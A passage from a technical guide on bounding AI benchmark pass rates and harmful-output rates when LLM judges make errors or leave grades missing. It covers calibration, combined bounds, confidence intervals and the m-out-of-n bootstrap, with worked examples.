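Let *w* be the share of graded answers that the judge passed, and suppose that at most a share *e* of its grades are wrong. The true pass rate is lowest if every wrong grade is a false pass and highest if every wrong grade is a false fail, so

*w* − *e* ≤ true pass rate ≤ *w* + *e*

with the bounds stopping at 0 and 1. In the example, *w* is 510/850, or 0.60. If up to a tenth of the grades are wrong, the true pass rate among the graded answers is between 0.50 and 0.70.

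*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) proves that these bounds are sharp for any probability and applies them to American household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in incomes for households that did not fully answer its survey, at most 12.1% of all households. Its figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. If the filled-in incomes could be wrong in any way, the share that would have reported less than $30,000 is between 39.4% and 63.6%. A reader can treat a benchmark score the same way if the developer discloses how many grades it imputed but not what they were.

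The bounds are narrower if errors occur independently of the true grade. They become (*w* − *e*)/(1 − *e*) and *w*/(1 − *e*), or 0.556 and 0.667 in the example. Horowitz and Manski call this case contaminated sampling, and the general case corrupted sampling. The narrower bounds apply when a software fault overwrites a random tenth of the grades, but not when a judge marks wrong answers correct because they sound confident, since those errors depend on the answer.

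The argument became better known through the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). It was partly a criticism of robust statistics, which looks for single estimates that a few bad observations can't change much. Horowitz and Manski argue that although such an estimate doesn't require a value for *e*, nobody can say how far it might be from the truth without a limit on the error rate. I think the same applies to a judge's pass rate published without an error rate.

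### What agreement among judges can't show

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that an evaluator who doesn't know *e* can't make up for it by having several judges grade every answer and trusting the verdicts on which they agree. Without outside evidence of the judges' accuracy, the true pass rate could be anything from 0 to 1, however many judges there are and however often they agree.

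To prove this, suppose the judges' votes follow the same pattern for good answers as for bad ones. The votes then carry no information about quality, and the log would look the same whatever the true pass rate was. The log can't rule this out because it doesn't record which answers were good. For example, five judges could agree on every answer because they all reward length. Language models often learn from similar data, so shared mistakes are a realistic worry.

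Assuming that good answers get at least as many passing votes as bad ones doesn't help, because "at least as many" allows for equal numbers. More tasks don't help either. Suppose a method always reports an interval, and the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time however bad the judges are. The paper shows that the method must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

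### Bounds from a judge's minimum accuracy

The missing evidence can come from calibration, in which people grade some answers that the judge has also graded. Calibration measures two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing answers that it fails. Suppose sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity is at least *b*. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows that

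(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ true pass rate ≤ *w*/*a*

again stopping at 0 and 1. To prove this, let *θ* be the true pass rate, and let *w*₁ and *w*₀ be the judge's average scores for truly passing and truly failing answers. The overall average is

*w* = *θw*₁ + (1 − *θ*)*w*₀

For the upper bound, *w*₁ is at least *a* and *w*₀ at least 0, so *w* is at least *θa*. Dividing by *a* gives *θ* ≤ *w*/*a*. For the lower bound, *w*₁ is at most 1 and *w*₀ at most 1 − *b*, so *w* is at most *θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *b* + *bθ*. Rearranging gives *θ* ≥ (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*.

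With *a* and *b* both 0.9, the true pass rate among the 850 graded answers is between 0.556 and 0.667. Such a judge gets at most a tenth of its grades wrong, so the earlier bounds of 0.50 and 0.70 still hold, but they are no longer sharp. If the true rate were 0.70, the judge would have passed at most 0.60/0.70, or 86%, of the good answers, which is below its minimum sensitivity.

Most work on correcting judges aims for a single number instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels. If sensitivity is exactly *s* and specificity is exactly *t*, the true rate is

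(*w* + *t* − 1)/(*s* + *t* − 1)

which gives 0.625 when both are 0.9. The bounds are wider because *a* and *b* are only minimums. At the upper bound the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and makes no false passes, and at the lower bound it has a specificity of 0.9 and makes no false fails.

A calibration set usually gives an upper limit on the judge's accuracy as well as a lower one. If sensitivity and specificity are both between 0.85 and 0.95, putting the extreme combinations into the formula gives a true rate between 0.563 and 0.688. With only the lower limits of 0.85, the range would be wider, from 0.529 to 0.706.

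Specificity matters most when the evaluator is trying to show that a rare harm occurs. Suppose a judge flags 8% of a model's answers as harmful, and its sensitivity and specificity for detecting harm are both at least 0.9. The harmful-output rate is then between 0 and 0.089, because every flag could be a false alarm. The lower bound rises above zero only if specificity is above 0.92. To show that harm is rare, the evaluator needs high sensitivity, since a judge that might miss half of the harmful answers doubles the upper bound compared with a judge that misses none.

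*Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a related adjustment when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. The judge would flag 14% of the answers from a model that fails 5% of the time, so the evaluator should compare the judge's flag rate with 14%, not 5%.

### Graded scores and named judges

For pass/fail verdicts, the bounds from *a* and *b* are sharp. A graded score can give tighter bounds, because its full distribution contains information that its average does not.

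In a simulation, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* has one judge answer the same yes/no question five times for each item. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The true rate is 0.65, the average score is 0.568, and the scores are distributed as follows:

| "Yes" answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 11.8% | 13.7% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 20.8% | 20.7% |

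For a graded score, *a* is the minimum average score of true positives, and *b* is the minimum average of 1 minus the score for true negatives. With both at 0.70, the simple bounds are 0.383 and 0.812. Reaching the upper bound would require the other 18.8% of items to score zero, but only 11.8% did. Reaching the lower bound would require 38.3% of items to have a perfect score, but only 20.7% did.

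To find the sharp bounds, the evaluator sorts the items by score. For a given true rate *θ*, the true positives have the highest possible average score if they are the top share *θ* of the items. The evaluator keeps *θ* only if that top group averages at least 0.70 and the remaining items average at most 0.30. For example, a rate of 0.812 is impossible because the top group averages only 0.683. The bounds narrow to 0.479 and 0.784, which reduces the width from 0.429 to 0.305 without new data or assumptions.

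The paper also tests its bounds on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. The experts found 65.0% toxic. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, had each labelled every response:

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391 to 0.730 |
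| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156 to 0.789 |
| Vote counts only | 0.439 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.348 to 0.731 |

The true rate must satisfy all three judges' bounds, so it is between 0.497 and 0.707. These are GPT-4's bounds, and the two weaker judges' bounds do not narrow the range. If the log had recorded only how many judges flagged each response, the evaluator would have had to use the judges' average accuracy, and the range would have been 0.383 wide instead of 0.209. Only these counts were available for another 28,194 responses. Applying the same average accuracy to them gives a lower bound of 0.554 and an uninformative upper bound of 1.

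Unanimous votes were sometimes wrong too. All three models missed 14.2% of the toxic responses, and all three flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones.

These bounds treat the measured accuracies as exact minimums, although they are estimates from a finite sample. Replacing the accuracies with their lower confidence limits widens the named judges' bounds to 0.468 and 0.744. The wider bounds are still slightly optimistic, because the accuracies and the flag rates come from the same 1,000 responses. The paper recommends calibrating on a separate sample.

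Human graders also make mistakes. Three annotators agreed with the expert labels on 84% to 86% of the responses, compared with 82% for GPT-4. The first annotator's labels would have given bounds of 0.501 and 0.682, not much narrower than GPT-4's. So an evaluator who calibrates a judge against one person's grades is partly measuring that person's errors.

### Calibration that does not carry over

A quick way to check a judge is to read some of the answers it passed and count how many deserved to pass. This measures a predictive value, which depends on how good the answers are as well as on the judge. If a judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, about 94% of its passes are correct when the model's true pass rate is 0.625, but only 69% are when it is 0.2. An evaluator who applied the 94% figure to the weaker model would overstate its performance.

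Economists disagreed about a similar choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative tests were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this assumption already restricts how common the infection can be. For example, if 10% of tests came back positive, the assumption would imply that the tests detected only 22% to 53% of infections, far below any plausible figure. Stoye instead assumed a range for sensitivity, the share of infections that tests detect, because medical studies measure it directly and the same range can be plausible whether infection is rare or common.

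Sensitivity and specificity may still change from one AI agent to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which has expert labels for agents' work on websites. For three judges, sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a judge calibrated mostly on short runs would be unreliable for an agent that produces long ones.

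Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the calibration runs. Agent A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks, but its runs are long, and the judge passes only 70% of its successes, along with 10% of its failures. The judge therefore passes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%, of A's runs, which the usual correction turns into 52.5%. Agent B succeeds on 60% of tasks with runs like those in the calibration set, so its corrected score is 60%, higher than A's although A is better. Treating the calibration values as minimums for sensitivity and specificity doesn't avoid the problem, since *a* = *b* = 0.9 puts A's success rate between 46.7% and 57.8%, well below the true 70%.

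Ameur and colleagues give the general formula for this error. If the calibrated rates are *s* and *t*, and the judge's actual rates for the new agent are *s*′ and *t*′, the corrected score is off by

[*θ*(*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − *θ*)(*t* − *t*′)]/(*s* + *t* − 1)

For agent A this is 0.7 × (−0.2)/0.8, or −0.175. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make things worse. If the judge recognises a certain kind of success only 18% of the time, the majority of three independent votes will be right about it less than 9% of the time.

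One remedy is to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of run and correct only the kinds that the calibration set covers. The uncovered runs are then treated as ungraded, so their success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If successes on covered runs make up a share *v* of all runs, and uncovered runs make up a share *r*, the agent's success rate is between *v* and *v* + *r*. In one of the paper's examples, *v* is 0.445 and *r* is 0.20, so the bounds are 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate is 0.525. Assuming that the judge is as accurate on long runs as on short ones gives 0.431, which is below the lower bound.

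Defining the kinds of run more narrowly makes it more credible that the judge is equally accurate within each, but leaves more kinds with too few labels to be covered. Ameur and colleagues divide simulated runs into 48 kinds by length, task family and tool use, and count a kind as covered if it has at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 calibration labels, the covered kinds contain only 21% of the new agent's runs on average. With 4,800 labels they contain 80%, and the bounds are still about 0.20 wide.

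Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend that people grade a random sample of the new agent's own runs. In the 1,000-task example, suppose people regrade a random 100 of the 850 graded answers. If the judge passed 60 of these and the people pass 64, the evaluator adds 0.04 to the judge's overall pass rate and gets 0.64. This corrects the judge's average error whatever its cause, apart from sampling error. The paper uses a more refined version that also predicts each grade from the features of the run. With a random 12% of runs audited, this version's average error was about 0.02 in the 48-kind simulation, compared with 0.077 for separate corrections based on 4,800 calibration labels.

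In another simulation with four agents, correcting every agent with the same two accuracy figures never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. The largest bias was 0.245, compared with less than 0.003 with random audits. These results come from partly synthetic data, and the method treats the human grades as correct, so the audits would probably perform no better than this in practice.

### Combining wrong grades with missing ones

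An answer with no grade can't also have a wrong grade. The evaluator should therefore allow for judge error only among the graded answers and let the ungraded ones range from all failing to all passing. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011), in *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error*, combine the two problems this way for household surveys. If *L* and *U* are the bounds for the graded answers and *m* is the share with no grade, the bounds for all tasks are

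(1 − *m*)*L* ≤ true pass rate ≤ (1 − *m*)*U* + *m*

For underlying capability in the 1,000-task example, with a minimum sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, this gives:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Ungraded | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 0.472 | 0.717 |

The width is 0.244, of which 0.15 comes from missing grades and 0.094 from possible judge errors. The width is the sum of these two parts, as Manski and Molinari showed for untested people and inaccurate tests.

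An evaluator who corrects the earlier bounds of 0.51 and 0.66 as if each were a judge's pass rate counts some of the uncertainty twice. The resulting interval, 0.456 to 0.733, is too wide because it allows for judge errors on answers that the judge never graded.

For delivered performance, the 100 refusals are known failures, so only the 50 unreadable verdicts are missing. The lower bound is still 0.472, but the upper bound falls to 0.617. Graded answers that the calibration doesn't cover should be counted as ungraded. If there are 100 of them and the judge passed 60% of the remaining 750, capability is between 0.417 and 0.75.

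Judge error also changes the bounds that rely on assumptions about the missing grades. Monotone selection assumes that ungraded answers pass no more often than graded ones, which previously put capability at 0.60 or below. But the graded answers' true pass rate could now be as high as 0.667. The ungraded answers' pass rate could then be that high too, so the upper bound for all tasks rises to 0.667.

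Nicoletti and colleagues show that bounds allowing for both missing and misreported data can still be useful. They studied poverty in ten European countries, where between 7% and 20% of people lived in households with incomplete income data. To set a limit on the errors in reported incomes, they used a Norwegian study that had compared survey answers with official records. The bounds were between 0.055 and 0.101 wide. Ignoring sampling error, this was narrow enough to show that the poverty rate was lower in Denmark (0.074 to 0.136) than in Greece (0.147 to 0.235). Missing data caused at least two thirds of the width in every country.

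Splitting the width this way helps an evaluator decide what to fix. In the 1,000-task example, recovering the 50 unreadable verdicts with the same judge would reduce the width from 0.244 to 0.20. Showing that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are at least 0.95 instead of 0.9 would reduce it from 0.244 to 0.195. The better choice depends on whether it is easier to recover those verdicts or to collect enough human grades to show that the judge is that accurate.

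## Estimating the bounds from a limited number of tasks

The lower bound of 0.51 on the model's underlying capability comes from 510 passes on 1,000 tasks. Another 1,000 tasks of the same kind might have given 495 or 530 passes. Whether this variation matters depends on which quantity we want to estimate.

### Fixed benchmarks and sampled tasks

Some evaluators only want to know how the model did on the tasks in the benchmark. Those tasks are the whole population, so the bounds of 0.51 and 0.66 have no sampling error. Others treat the benchmark as a sample from something larger, such as all the coding requests a company's staff might make. The two numbers then estimate the ends of the population's identified set, and each needs a margin for sampling error. Banks and colleagues interpret their inequality bounds in both ways.

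The second reading makes sense only if the tasks are roughly a random sample of the population. People who build benchmarks often choose tasks because they are hard or easy to grade, and confidence intervals don't account for this selection.

The pass rate on a fixed benchmark can still have sampling error if the model's answers to the same prompt vary and the target is the average over all its possible answers. Suppose about half the answers pass, the model always gets the same result on 800 of the 1,000 tasks, and it has an independent 50% chance of passing each of the other 200. The standard error of the pass rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is then √(0.2 × 0.25/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. If the tasks are themselves a random sample, it is 1.6 points.

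### Covering the true value or the whole identified set

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that contains its target in 95% of samples. With bounds, the target could be the whole identified set or only the true rate, which is somewhere inside it. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) introduced intervals for the true rate. An interval that contains the whole set also contains the true rate, so covering only the true rate takes a shorter interval.

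The lower and upper bounds on capability are both proportions, so their standard errors are √(0.51 × 0.49/1,000) = 0.0158 and √(0.66 × 0.34/1,000) = 0.0150.

| What the 95% interval should cover | Standard errors added at each end | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole identified set | 1.96 | 0.479 to 0.689 |
| The true capability | 1.645 | 0.484 to 0.685 |

An interval meant to cover the whole set can fail by starting too high or ending too low, so each error is allowed a 2.5% chance. The true capability can't be near both ends of the set, because they are about ten standard errors apart. If it is close to 0.51, an interval meant to cover just the true capability can realistically miss it only by starting too high, so that error can be allowed the full 5%.

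An evaluator reporting a score will usually want an interval that covers the true rate. An interval that covers the whole set is better if readers will make their own assumptions about the refusals, because it then has to hold under all of those assumptions.

The multiplier of 1.645 is too small when few grades are missing. If none are missing, the two ends coincide and the interval can again miss the true rate on either side, so it covers that rate only 90% of the time. Losing grades could even make the result look more precise. With 1,000 graded tasks and a pass rate of one half, the usual interval is 0.062 wide. If five grades were missing and the evaluator switched to 1.645, the interval would shrink to 0.057. Molinari describes such intervals as valid only pointwise. They work for any fixed, nonzero share of missing grades once there are enough tasks, but no number of tasks is enough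 for every such share.

Imbens and Manski solve this by letting the multiplier *C* depend on the estimated width *Δ*:

Φ(*C* + √*n* × *Δ*/*σ*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *n* is the number of tasks, and *σ* is √*n* times the larger of the two ends' standard errors. With 1,000 tasks and a *σ* of 0.5, *C* is 1.96 if no grades are missing, 1.74 if ten are, 1.66 if twenty are, and 1.645 if about fifty or more are.

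*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) shows that the proof implicitly assumes the width is estimated unusually well when it is close to zero. The working paper (Stoye, 2007) shows that missing grades meet this condition. If grades never go missing, the estimated width is exactly zero in every sample. The condition can fail when the two bounds come from different data, such as a lower bound from one harness and an upper bound from another. The estimated lower bound can then be above the upper one. Stoye's replacement interval treats small estimated widths as zero when choosing the multipliers. The interval is empty if the estimated bounds cross by too much, which is evidence against the assumptions behind them.

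Some evaluators will dislike a method that can return an empty interval. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) offers an alternative that also extends each end by a number of standard errors. But it requires well-behaved estimates of both ends, which are unlikely when each end is the tightest of several estimates.

### When several distributions attain a bound

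The bounds on a pass rate are proportions, so their sampling errors are roughly normal in a large sample. A bound on the Gini coefficient is the solution of an optimization problem, and its sampling error can have a different distribution.

Suppose 800 answers are all graded, with 200, 150, 250 and 200 in the four quarters of the scale from lowest to highest. The Gini coefficient is lowest, at 0.1875, when every answer in the first quarter scores 0.25, every answer in the second scores 0.50, every answer in the top quarter scores 0.75, and the answers in the third quarter all share any one score from 0.50 to 0.75.

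If a different sample had eight more answers in the third bin and eight fewer in the second, the lower bound would come from setting the third bin to 0.75, and it would fall to 0.186. If eight answers had moved the other way, the lower bound would come from setting the third bin to 0.50, and it would still be 0.1875. So this kind of sampling error can lower the estimated bound but never raise it.

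A function like this is called directionally differentiable because it has a slope in every direction. At the kink, the slopes in opposite directions don't match, so normally distributed errors in the grade shares produce skewed errors in the bound.

The kink matters only when two solutions are nearly tied. In the 1,000-task example, the lower bound on the Gini is 0.147, and the next-best threshold gives 0.159. That gap is about three standard errors of the difference, so the kink has little effect. Under the normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the true Gini is about 0.137 to 0.517, compared with estimated bounds of 0.147 and 0.499. With the same grade shares and only 100 tasks, the gap would be about one standard error, and the approximation would be less reliable.

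Banks and colleagues prove that the errors in their estimated bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the error in an average does, even when solutions tie. The proof has several conditions:

- The scale must have known ends, and the estimated grade shares and totals must have approximately normal errors.
- The number of different values needed to attain each bound can't grow with the number of tasks. A fixed rubric ensures this.
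- The restrictions must leave some room. A published mean of 0.426, when the grades allow nothing below 0.425, comes close to violating this.
- The solutions must be stable. No group of answers in a solution can be nearly empty, and no two of its values can be about to merge.
- For the Gini, average quality must stay away from zero.

An evaluator can check most of these from the solved problem. In the example, the distribution with the highest Gini has only four of the 1,000 answers at 0.75, so that group is nearly empty. This is probably harmless, because moving those four answers to 1 barely changes the Gini.

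Quantile ratios also require that neither quantile is at the boundary between two bins. Among the 850 graded answers, exactly 70% are in the lowest three bins. The upper bound on the ratio of the 70th percentile to the median would be 1.5 if a new sample had slightly more than 70% in those bins, and 2 if it had slightly less. If the true share were exactly 70%, the estimated bound would keep switching between these values from sample to sample, even with more tasks.

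### The m-out-of-n bootstrap

A bootstrap approximates sampling error by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the log, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each resample. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the log contains, and it can fail at a kink. Even if the population has an exact tie, the log almost never does, so the resamples scatter around a point slightly to one side of the kink and give the wrong shape for the distribution of the sampling error.

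Drawing fewer tasks makes the draws scatter more widely than the log's sampling error, so they reach both sides of the kink. This is the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, which Banks and colleagues recommend. The number drawn, *m*, should grow with *n* but be a shrinking fraction of it. A common choice is *n* raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, rounded down. With 1,000 tasks and a power of 0.75, *m* is 177.

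For the Gini coefficient in the 1,000-task example, the steps are:

1. Compute the bounds from the full log, which are 0.147 and 0.499.
2. Draw 177 tasks at random with replacement, including ungraded ones, and compute both bounds again from scratch.
3. Subtract the full log's bounds from the new ones and multiply both differences by √177.
4. Keep the larger of two numbers: the scaled difference for the lower bound, and minus the scaled difference for the upper bound.
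5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and let *c* be the 95th percentile of the numbers kept.
6. Report the interval from 0.147 − *c*/√1,000 to 0.499 + *c*/√1,000.

This interval covers the whole identified set. If one draw raised the lower bound by 0.03 and lowered the upper bound by 0.05, step 4 would keep 0.05 × √177, or 0.665. Dividing by √1,000 gives a margin of 0.021.

The division by √1,000 is easy to forget, but it is needed because bounds computed from draws of 177 tasks vary about 2.4 times as much as bounds computed from samples of 1,000. For the lower bound on capability, the correct 95% interval is 0.479 to 0.541, while the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled bounds would be about 0.436 and 0.584. Using these raw percentiles would also put any skew on the wrong side.

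Percentile intervals from other methods can also be too narrow. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) tested simple percentile intervals from a simulation method that works when the data determine a single value. When the data determined only a narrow range of values, intervals meant to cover the identified set 90% of the time covered it about 66% of the time.

The theory doesn't determine the best *m* for a given log. Banks and colleagues made 400 draws from their savings survey of 4,422 households, and set *m* to 4,422 raised to the power 0.9, or 1,910 households per draw. With 1,000 tasks, the same power would give 501 tasks per draw. An evaluator should report *m*, try more than one value, and be suspicious if the interval changes much.

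In the savings survey, the bounds on the Gini coefficient were 0.714 and 0.792. The bootstrap gave 95% intervals of 0.700 to 0.729 for the lower bound and 0.782 to 0.802 for the upper bound. These were almost the same as the intervals from the normal approximation, so any kink had little effect there.

Another fix keeps the bootstrap draws at full size. *Generalized Method of Moments with Partially Missing Data* (Franguridi and Moon, 2026) studies models in which some variables may be missing for any reason, and shows that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for them too. The paper's test first finds every solution within a small tolerance of the best. In each bootstrap draw, it then calculates the change at each of those solutions and keeps the smallest. This accounts for near-ties without smaller draws, but the analyst has to choose the tolerance instead of *m*.

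### Taking the tightest of several bounds

At the kink in the Gini example, sampling error lowered the lower bound, which made the interval too wide. But when an evaluator keeps the tightest of the bounds from several harnesses or topics, sampling error tends to make the interval too narrow.

Suppose five harnesses all have a true upper bound of 0.70, and the evaluator runs a different set of 1,000 tasks in each. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.0145 and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest of the five is below 0.70 about 97% of the time, and it averages 0.683. The highest of several estimated lower bounds tends to be too high for the same reason.

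In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) correct this by adding to each estimate a multiple of its standard error before choosing the lowest. An imprecise estimate then has to be much lower than the others to be chosen. In the earlier harness example, the upper bounds were 0.738 in Claude Code and 0.700 in Pi. Suppose a third harness has an upper bound of 0.66 from only 50 runs, and each harness ran different tasks.

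| Harness | Runs | Estimated upper bound | Standard error | Estimate plus 0.82 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.014 | 0.749 |
| Pi | 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.014 | **0.712** |
| Third harness | 50 | 0.660 | 0.067 | 0.715 |

Without the correction, the 50 runs would lower the upper bound to 0.66. With it, the bound is 0.712 and comes from Pi. The multiplier of 0.82 ensures that the corrected bound is no lower than the true one at least half the time, even if all three true bounds are equal. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this property half-median unbiasedness and aim for it because no estimator of such a bound can be exactly unbiased in general. Raising the multiplier to 2.12 gives a one-sided 95% confidence limit of 0.731.

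These multipliers assume independent errors. If the harnesses ran the same tasks, the evaluator would find the multiplier by simulating correlated errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues also drop bounds that are clearly not the tightest before choosing the multiplier. In the harness example, the lower bound was 0.570 for Claude Code and 0.207 for Pi, so Pi's would be dropped and Claude Code's would need almost no correction.

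An ordinary standard error for the tightest estimated bound is not enough because, as *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out, it ignores the uncertainty in the other estimated bounds, any of which might be the one that is truly tightest.

The problem also arises in real data. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the share of American college graduates who would earn more than a certain wage, using scores on a military aptitude test as a monotone instrument. The estimated bound was lowest at very high scores, where the estimates were also least precise. After the correction, the lowest point was at a quite different score. The same problem is likely when an evaluator splits tasks by difficulty and the hardest or easiest group is small.

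### Related tasks and repeated runs

The standard errors above assume that tasks are independent. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same document or codebase, and a model that misunderstands it may fail them all. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come in 100 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. This multiplies the variance of each end by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 95% interval for capability widens from [0.484, 0.685] to [0.466, 0.701].

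The correlation can differ between the two bounds, because refusals often cluster by topic. If the 100 refusals made up ten complete groups of tasks on pathogen biology, the standard error of the refused share would be 3 percentage points instead of 0.9. Another sample of 100 groups could easily have seven or thirteen such groups, so the width of the bounds would also be uncertain.

If the groups are equal in size, an evaluator can allow for this by computing the lower and upper bounds separately within each group. The standard error of each bound is the standard deviation of its values across groups, divided by the square root of the number of groups. A bootstrap should draw whole groups, and *n* and *m* should count groups. With 100 groups and a power of 0.75, *m* is only 31.

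Repeated runs of one task also form a group. Suppose the 1,000 results came from running 200 sampled tasks five times each. If every task gave the same result each time, the repeats would add no information, and the interval would be [0.452, 0.715]. If the target is the model's average performance on only those 200 tasks, the repeats reduce the error. Ungraded runs still need worst-case values.

### Totals that cannot be resampled

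A published mean of the exact scores can narrow the bounds on the Gini, but it complicates the bootstrap. Someone who has only the coarse grades can resample them but can't calculate the mean exact score for each resample.

Keeping the published mean fixed doesn't work. Suppose the 850 graded answers have a published mean of 0.44. The lowest mean that fits their grades is 0.425, but this minimum varies between draws. In nearly a quarter of draws of 177 answers, it would be above 0.44, so no set of scores could fit both the grades and the published mean.

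Banks and colleagues recommend leaving out any total that can't be resampled when calculating the confidence interval. With a published mean of 0.55, the bounds on the Gini for the graded answers are 0.173 and 0.391. Without the mean, they are 0.167 and 0.410, and the confidence interval has to start from these wider bounds. The tighter bounds still hold for a fixed benchmark, where the mean is a fact about the tasks.

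A developer can solve the problem by resampling its own exact scores and publishing the mean and the grade counts for each draw. It could instead publish the standard error of the mean and the correlations between the mean and the grade counts, which would let outsiders simulate the draws. Bounds that rely on a judge's measured accuracy need similar information about the calibration set, because that set is also a sample.

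### Small samples and extreme rates

Imbens and Manski's proof requires the variance of the graded outcomes to stay above some positive minimum. Safety rates are often so close to zero that the variance is too, so the proof offers little assurance. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to harmful requests are harmful, and an evaluator samples 100 requests and grades every answer. There is a 37% chance that none of the answers is harmful. In that case the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true rate. The interval is supposed to cover the true rate 95% of the time, but here it does so at most 63% of the time.

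For pass rates and harmful-output rates, the evaluator can use exact binomial limits instead of the normal approximation. Suppose 2 of 1,000 answers are harmful and 3 verdicts are unreadable, so the estimated bounds on the harmful-output rate are 0.002 and 0.005. The evaluator finds the exact lower limit for 2 events in 1,000 and the exact upper limit for 5, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each. The resulting interval, 0.0002 to 0.0116, covers the whole identified set at least 95% of the time if the tasks are independent. The normal approximation would give an upper limit of only 0.0094.

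Nonlinear summaries have no equally simple fix. The *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap can make rare grades harder to study because its draws are small. If only 5 of 1,000 answers are in the lowest bin, about 41% of draws of 177 answers will contain none of those 5.

The existing simulations are a limited guide. Franguridi and Moon simulated a regression with 1,000 observations in which a tenth of the values of one variable were missing completely at random. Their estimates were close to the true identified set, and the confidence regions were fairly narrow. They conclude that the method works well for moderately large samples and bounded data. Chernozhukov and colleagues report good coverage in their experiments, although a rival method did better for some shapes of bound. In the main text of their paper, Banks and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works in large samples but don't simulate how often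 its intervals cover the true bounds.

These economics studies do not show how the bootstrap performs with 100 tasks, a failure rate below 1%, or refusals concentrated in a few topics. An evaluator can test this for a particular benchmark by simulation. The evaluator chooses grade shares and grouping similar to those in the log and calculates the true bounds. The next step is to generate 1,000 artificial logs, compute a bootstrap interval from each, and count how many intervals contain those bounds. For a good 95% method, the count should be about 950, and a count much below 935 would be a reason not to use the method on that benchmark.

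## Judging whether the bounds are informative enough

Whether bounds are narrow enough depends on the decision they will be used to make. In the 1,000-task example, underlying capability is between 0.51 and 0.66. This shows that the model can pass more than half the tasks, but not whether it can pass 60%. An interval from 0.59 to 0.61 would be much narrower but no more useful to a buyer who requires 60%.

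Often only one end of the interval matters. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* reanalyses a trial of colorectal cancer screening in which some participants didn't follow the protocol. Without assumptions, the bounds were too wide to show much about whether screening works. Under fairly mild assumptions, screening everyone would have cut the risk of cancer by at most 0.6 percentage points. The smallest possible benefit was less clear, but a health service could still use the maximum when deciding whether screening is worth its cost.

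Wide bounds can also be enough when the difference is large. Banks and colleagues point out that the American income table for 1929 had only eight brackets, yet the lowest Gini coefficient that fits it is above current estimates for recent decades.

### A 1% limit on harmful outputs

Suppose a developer has promised that at most 1% of a model's answers to a set of 2,000 prompts are harmful. The judge marks 10 answers as harmful and 1,950 as harmless, and its verdicts on the other 40 are unreadable. The share of harmful answers is therefore between 10/2,000 and 50/2,000, or 0.5% and 2.5%. The 1% limit is inside that range, so the developer can't tell whether the model meets it.

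The limit allows 20 harmful answers, and the judge has already found 10, so the model meets the limit if no more than 10 of the 40 ungraded answers are harmful. People can read those answers one at a time and stop when they have found 30 harmless ones, which proves that the model meets the limit, or 11 harmful ones, which proves that it doesn't.

These bounds treat the 2,000 prompts as the whole population. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger one, the developer must also allow for sampling error. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful rate is below 1% only if at most 12 of the 2,000 answers are harmful, so at least 38 of the 40 ungraded answers would have to be harmless.

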